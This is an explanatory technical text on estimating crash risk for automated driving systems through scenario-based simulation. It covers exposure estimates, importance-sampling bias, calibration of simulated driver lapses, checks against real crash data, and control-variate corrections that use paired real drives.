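*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes an approval process that treats how often each type of scenario occurs (its exposure) separately from the distribution of its details. Under this process, no type may cause harm of a given severity more often than a tolerable rate. Because the limit applies to each type and not to the total, splitting one type into ten raises the tolerable total for the same driving tenfold unless testers lower the limit for each.

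### The TNO risk calculation

TNO, a Dutch research institute, has developed this arithmetic into a method for estimating injuries. *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) presents the method as an alternative to the ratings in ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics. Under ISO 26262, engineers score a hazard for exposure, severity and how hard it is to control, and the sum puts it on one of five levels. de Gelder and colleagues object that the scores depend on who gives them and that five levels can show only large changes in risk.

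Their method first lists the scenario categories the system will meet in the conditions it is designed for. The expected number of encounters per hour with each category is estimated from recorded driving. Simulation then gives the probability that an encounter ends in a harmful event such as a collision, and an injury model gives the probability that the event injures someone. Multiplying the three gives the expected injuries per hour for that category. The researchers illustrated the method on a system that controls a car's speed and following distance, in three types of scenario.

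*When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) reports 6,316 cut-ins in more than 110,000 kilometres of European motorway driving, or about one every 17 kilometres. At 100 kilometres an hour, that is 5.7 cut-ins an hour. If one cut-in in a million ended in a crash and one crash in ten injured someone, cut-ins would cause an injury about every 1.7 million hours.

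Adding up the risks of the categories gives an upper bound on the total risk, because a scene that belongs to two categories counts twice. The bound holds only if the categories cover everything the vehicle can meet. Op den Camp and colleagues warn against testing only the scenes that look critical, since a scene that is easy for one system can be dangerous for another.

The method usually treats encounters as a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently at a constant average rate. Real cut-ins probably bunch in dense traffic. Bunching doesn't change the average, but it makes the estimate of exposure less certain than it would be if the 6,316 cut-ins were independent.

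### What an unbiased estimate can still get wrong

An unbiased estimate is correct on average for the base distribution p, but not necessarily for real roads. If p misstates how often something happens on the road, the weights carry that error into the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore called a model of natural traffic a prerequisite for unbiased simulated tests, and they built their 2021 model from the Safety Pilot recordings and a second Michigan driving study.

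In the earlier example, the system fails when a normal variable exceeds 5, which has a probability of 2.9×10⁻⁷ with a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 1.1, the probability is 2.7×10⁻⁶, about 9.6 times higher. More sampling would not reveal this error. A million draws from the proposal centred on 5 would narrow the 90% interval to plus or minus 0.4%, but the estimate would still be almost ten times too low.

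More recordings would improve the estimate, but slowly. From 1,000 recorded values, a tester can estimate the standard deviation to within about 3.7% at 90% confidence. That leaves the failure probability between 1.0×10⁻⁷ and 7.1×10⁻⁷, a sevenfold range. The range also assumes that the normal curve still holds at 5, which the tester can't check from the data, because the largest of 1,000 normal values is usually a little above 3.

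The curve could be wrong in a way that hardly shows in ordinary driving. Suppose one driver in 1,000 is distracted and has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Across all drivers, the standard deviation rises only to 1.0015, but the failure probability rises 23-fold. Nearly all the failures come from the distracted drivers, and 1,000 recordings would include about one distracted driver.

The TNO data have the same shortage. The Dutch part contains 2,195 cut-ins in about 35,000 kilometres and the German part 161 in about 2,500, so the exposure is almost identical in the two countries, at one cut-in every 16 kilometres. The gaps seem to differ, since the most common time headway (the gap divided by the following car's speed) was 0.65 seconds in the Netherlands and 0.85 in Germany. Op den Camp and colleagues say the German sample is too small to support conclusions about the difference. With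 only 161 cut-ins, it is also far too small to show what the most dangerous one in a thousand looks like.

### Conditions that go together

Testers often fit a separate curve to each variable and multiply the probabilities, which assumes the variables are independent. Suppose a system fails when the sum of two normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, exceeds 7.07. If the variables are independent, the failure probability is again 2.9×10⁻⁷. A correlation of 0.2 makes it about nine times higher, and a correlation of −0.2 makes it about 25 times lower. Each variable's own curve is the same in all three cases.

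Dangerous conditions can offset each other. Op den Camp and colleagues found that drivers who cut in with a short headway moved across more slowly. When the headway was below one second, the gap also tended to close more slowly. A model that drew headway and closing speed independently would therefore produce too many cut-ins that were both tight and fast, and would probably overstate the crash rate. Assuming independence could instead understate the rate where dangerous conditions occur together, as when rain lengthens braking distances and makes cameras less reliable.

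### Traffic that reacts to the vehicle

The simplest way to simulate realistic traffic is to replay recorded vehicles. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that replayed vehicles don't react. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the vehicle behind may drive into it. Statistical traffic models can react, but according to Lu and colleagues they typically assume that road users act independently and so miss much of the interaction.

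An automated vehicle also affects its own exposure. If it leaves longer gaps than people do, more drivers may cut in, though each cut-in may be less dangerous. Both the number and the severity of cut-ins would then differ from those in recordings of human drivers. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, makes this criticism of exposure estimates based on human traffic. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) applies it to the TNO method and also calls the validity of the simulations debatable. The different gaps that drivers leave in front of Waymo's cars, described earlier, suggest that the problem also arises in practice.

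A developer could collect exposure data with the automated vehicle itself, but a new software version that keeps a different distance from other vehicles would make some of those data obsolete.

### A learned model of one roundabout

In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce ordinary traffic and its crashes in one model. They recorded vehicles 2.5 times a second with roadside sensors at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. They then trained a neural network to predict the next movements of all vehicles together, so it can represent one driver yielding to another.

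The recordings consist almost entirely of normal driving, so the network is inaccurate when vehicles get close and on its own would produce far too many crashes. The researchers therefore added a second network that corrects predicted movements to a safe alternative when they are about to conflict. With a certain probability, the simulator skips this correction and lets the dangerous movement happen. The researchers adjusted that probability until the simulated crashes matched the recorded ones.

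In about 15,000 simulated hours, the model produced 1.25×10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre, compared with 1.21×10⁻⁴ in reality. The mix of crash types and severities also resembled police reports from 2016 to 2020. Because the researchers had tuned the model to crash statistics, including the rate and types, these matches mainly show that the tuning worked. The model also reproduced the distances between vehicles in near misses and the post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it. Those results are probably better evidence that the model is realistic, because the paper names only crash statistics as examples of tuning targets.

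As in the Autoware assessment, the simulator counts minor contacts that police reports leave out. If the recorded rate includes only reported crashes, a simulator whose total contact rate matches it produces too few contacts.

The model covers only one busy roundabout. Its crash rate is about 65 times the Michigan average, as expected where every metre is a conflict area. The researchers also modelled a small network that joins a roundabout and a four-way stop, but the "real" traffic for it came from another simulator, so the experiment shows that the method can learn a larger network but doesn't show that the network resembles a real road.

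### Calibrating drivers' mistakes

The Michigan group's October 2026 safety assessment gives simulated drivers lapses instead of learning crashes from rare recordings. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, each driver has a small probability at every time step of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This resembles the distracted driver in the example above, whose lapses account for most of the failure rate but don't show up in the average.

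The group starts from published research that attributes 41% of crashes to recognition errors such as inattention, 33% to decision errors, 11% to performance errors in controlling the vehicle and 7% to sleep. It simulates traffic, counts how many crashes of each type come from each kind of error, and then multiplies each error's probability by a correction factor between 0.5 and 2.

Suppose the simulation produces 0.8 rear-end crashes per million miles, 0.6 from recognition errors and 0.2 from decision errors. It also produces 0.8 angle crashes, in which one vehicle hits the side of another, with the two contributions reversed. Police records show 1.00 rear-end and 0.76 angle crashes. Factors of 1.4 for recognition and 0.8 for decision errors give

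- rear-end: 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.00
- angle: 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76

With more types of crash, an exact match may be impossible, so the group chooses the factors that minimise the total absolute difference.

The assumption that crashes rise in proportion to errors fails when a crash requires two drivers to be inattentive at once. Multiplying each driver's lapse rate by 1.4 would multiply the rate of such crashes by 1.96. Part I acknowledges that proportionality holds only for small changes. The group therefore simulates again and repeats the calculation after each adjustment, and the bounds keep each adjustment from being too large.

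*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports a simulated rate of 2.93×10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, against a recorded target of 3.00×10⁻⁶. The mix of crash types and locations resembled that of Ann Arbor. But the target is an average for Michigan, while the simulated roads are those of Mcity, where six signalised intersections and three roundabouts lie close together. Judging by Yan and colleagues' roundabout, ordinary drivers on such a layout would crash more often per mile than the state average. The study also had no real data for checking traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

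A simulator that matches real crash data may also be wrong about how often drivers make mistakes that don't cause a crash because another driver reacts. In one model, a driver lapses once every 1,000 miles and the other driver avoids the crash 99.9% of the time. In another, a driver lapses once every 100,000 miles and the other avoids it 90% of the time. Both give one crash per million miles between human drivers. An automated car that avoids a crash after only half of these lapses would crash once every 2,000 miles in the first model and once every 200,000 in the second. Near-miss data could distinguish the two models, since the first has about 100 times as many lapses that don't end in a crash. Yan and colleagues compared simulated and real near misses for their roundabout, but the validation in Part II covers only crash rates and types. The estimate of one crash every 332 miles for Autoware.Universe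 therefore depends on an untested rate of lapses.

### An outside check from real crashes

Automated vehicles have now had enough crashes on public roads to give some evidence of what simulated crashes should look like. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crashes that American operators of automated vehicles must report to the federal government with a national sample of police-reported crashes. It covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, of which 576 were driverless under the broader of two definitions. It compares the share of each crash type, so it doesn't need mileage data.

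Two differences between automated vehicles and human drivers held under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for automated vehicles as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind.

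These figures allow a test that crash statistics for human drivers don't. If a tester puts deployed driving software into simulated traffic, its crashes should show roughly the same pattern as its crashes on real roads. If the simulated drivers behind it always braked perfectly, for example, its car would seldom be hit from behind, and the mismatch would show that the traffic model lacks inattentive followers. The test works only for software with a public crash record, and 79% of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison involved Waymo.

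The check would not catch a simulator that made every type of crash ten times too common, because the shares would still be right. The check also relies on a language model, which Jang used to classify the operators' written descriptions. Its crash types agreed with the structured data 74% of the time. The finding on turns across traffic is the less secure one, because the structured data can't confirm that category. When Jang counted every crash involving a left turn or U-turn and adjusted the human crashes to similar driving conditions, the difference disappeared. Testers need mileage to calculate absolute crash rates, but few operators publish it. Jang cites an analysis that found driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

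### Reweighting the same episodes

A tester who doubts the base distribution p can check how much the estimated crash rate depends on it without running new simulations. The system's response to a given episode doesn't depend on how common that episode is, so the tester can keep the simulated results, replace p with an alternative p′, and recompute each weight as p′(x)/q(x).

The five draws from the first section were 4.3, 4.8, 5.1, 5.5 and 6.2. With a standard deviation of 1, the three failures gave an estimate of 5.2×10⁻⁷. With a standard deviation of 1.1, their weights become 2.0×10⁻⁵, 3.8×10⁻⁶ and 2.4×10⁻⁷, and the estimate becomes 4.7×10⁻⁶. The new estimate is 9.2 times as high, close to the 9.6-fold increase in the true probability. Five simulations are too few to measure the failure probability, but they show that it depends on the standard deviation.

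A regulator would learn far more from crash rates under several plausible base distributions than from a narrow interval under one. Calculating these rates by reweighting requires a record of every sampled variable and its probability under q. Reweighting works best when only a few variables change, such as starting speeds and gaps. If the alternative model changes hundreds of driver decisions in each episode, the new weights become as uneven as those in the earlier traffic examples. Reweighting also can't add episodes that q never produced, so it won't reveal a missed failure region or show what happens if the simulator calculates the vehicle's response incorrectly.

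### Comparing versions and choosing cautious assumptions

Some errors cancel when a developer compares two versions of the software in the same traffic. Suppose the old version fails above 5 and the new one above 5.2. The new version fails 2.9 times less often if the standard deviation is 1, and 2.4 times less often if it is 1.1. The larger standard deviation raises each version's failure rate about tenfold but changes the ratio between them much less.

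The cancellation depends on the two versions failing in similar situations. Suppose an update to the car in the table at the start of this section halves the pedestrian crashes to 0.10 per million miles but raises the cut-in crashes from 0.10 to 0.16. The total falls from 0.40 to 0.36, so the update looks like an improvement. But if vehicles actually meet hidden pedestrians half as often as assumed, the total rises from 0.30 to 0.31, and the update makes the car slightly less safe. A regulator also can't use a comparison to judge whether either version is safe enough.

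For that question, the tester can choose assumptions that should overstate the risk, for example by reporting the highest rate among the plausible base distributions. The truck study's use of sensor requirements as a noise model follows the same reasoning. But the effects of cautious assumptions multiply. If four inputs each raise the estimate by a factor of three, the result is 81 times too high, and a safe vehicle may be judged unsafe. It can also be hard to tell whether an assumption is cautious, as the truck study's assumption of independent sensor errors showed.

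### Correcting a simulator with a few real drives

Even if a simulator models traffic perfectly, it can misrepresent the vehicle, its sensors or the road. Part II attributes the simulator gap mainly to the difficulty of simulating realistic sensor inputs and human behaviour.

One way to measure the gap between simulation and real roads is to compare how often an event occurs in each. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) works through an example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator seems to underestimate the near-miss rate, but the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors and could be chance. The simulator does not reach the 95% confidence the example requires. The comparison uses near misses because 500 road scenarios would almost certainly contain no crash.

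Control variates make better use of a few real drives. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, pair each real drive with a simulation of the same situation, often by replaying the recording. Call the real results F and the simulated ones G, and let n be the number of pairs. The tester also runs k further situations in simulation only, with results G′. The estimate of the real average is

average of (F − βG) over the pairs + average of βG′ over the extra simulations,

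where β sets how strongly to rely on the simulator. For example, suppose the measure is the smallest distance to another road user. In 100 paired drives, the real average is 3.0 metres and the simulated average 3.4. In 10,000 further simulations, it is 3.6. With β = 1, the estimate is 3.0 − 3.4 + 3.6 = 3.2 metres. The pairs show that the simulator overstates the distance by 0.4 metres, and the extra simulations show that the paired drives were slightly more difficult than average.

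With the best β, the variance is

(1/n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)] × Var(F),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If ρ = 0.9 in this example, the 100 paired drives are worth about 505 unpaired ones. If ρ = 0.5, they are worth only 133. The correlation may be low in practice, since the simulated distance was a poor guide to the real one when researchers replayed Apollo's failures on a track. To raise it, Luo and colleagues train a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the scene. They report smaller variance in tests that included predicting real driving from a simulator.

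Related methods come from robotics. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few paired trials with many simulations to give confidence intervals that are valid for small samples, in tests of robots handling objects. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) uses control variates for learning rather than safety testing. According to the paper, mixing real and simulated data fails when the simulator is badly wrong, so the correction has to come from paired results.

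Estimating a crash rate still requires observing real crashes. When F records only whether a crash happened, 100 crash-free drives all give F = 0 and contain no information about how real and simulated crashes correspond. Luo and colleagues say that rare, extreme outcomes are critical to validation but not the focus of their work. By their formula, a correlation of 0.9 between real and simulated crashes would cut the number of real crashes needed for a relative half-width of 0.3 from about 30 to about 6. A car that crashes once in a million miles would still need to drive about 6 million miles on real roads.
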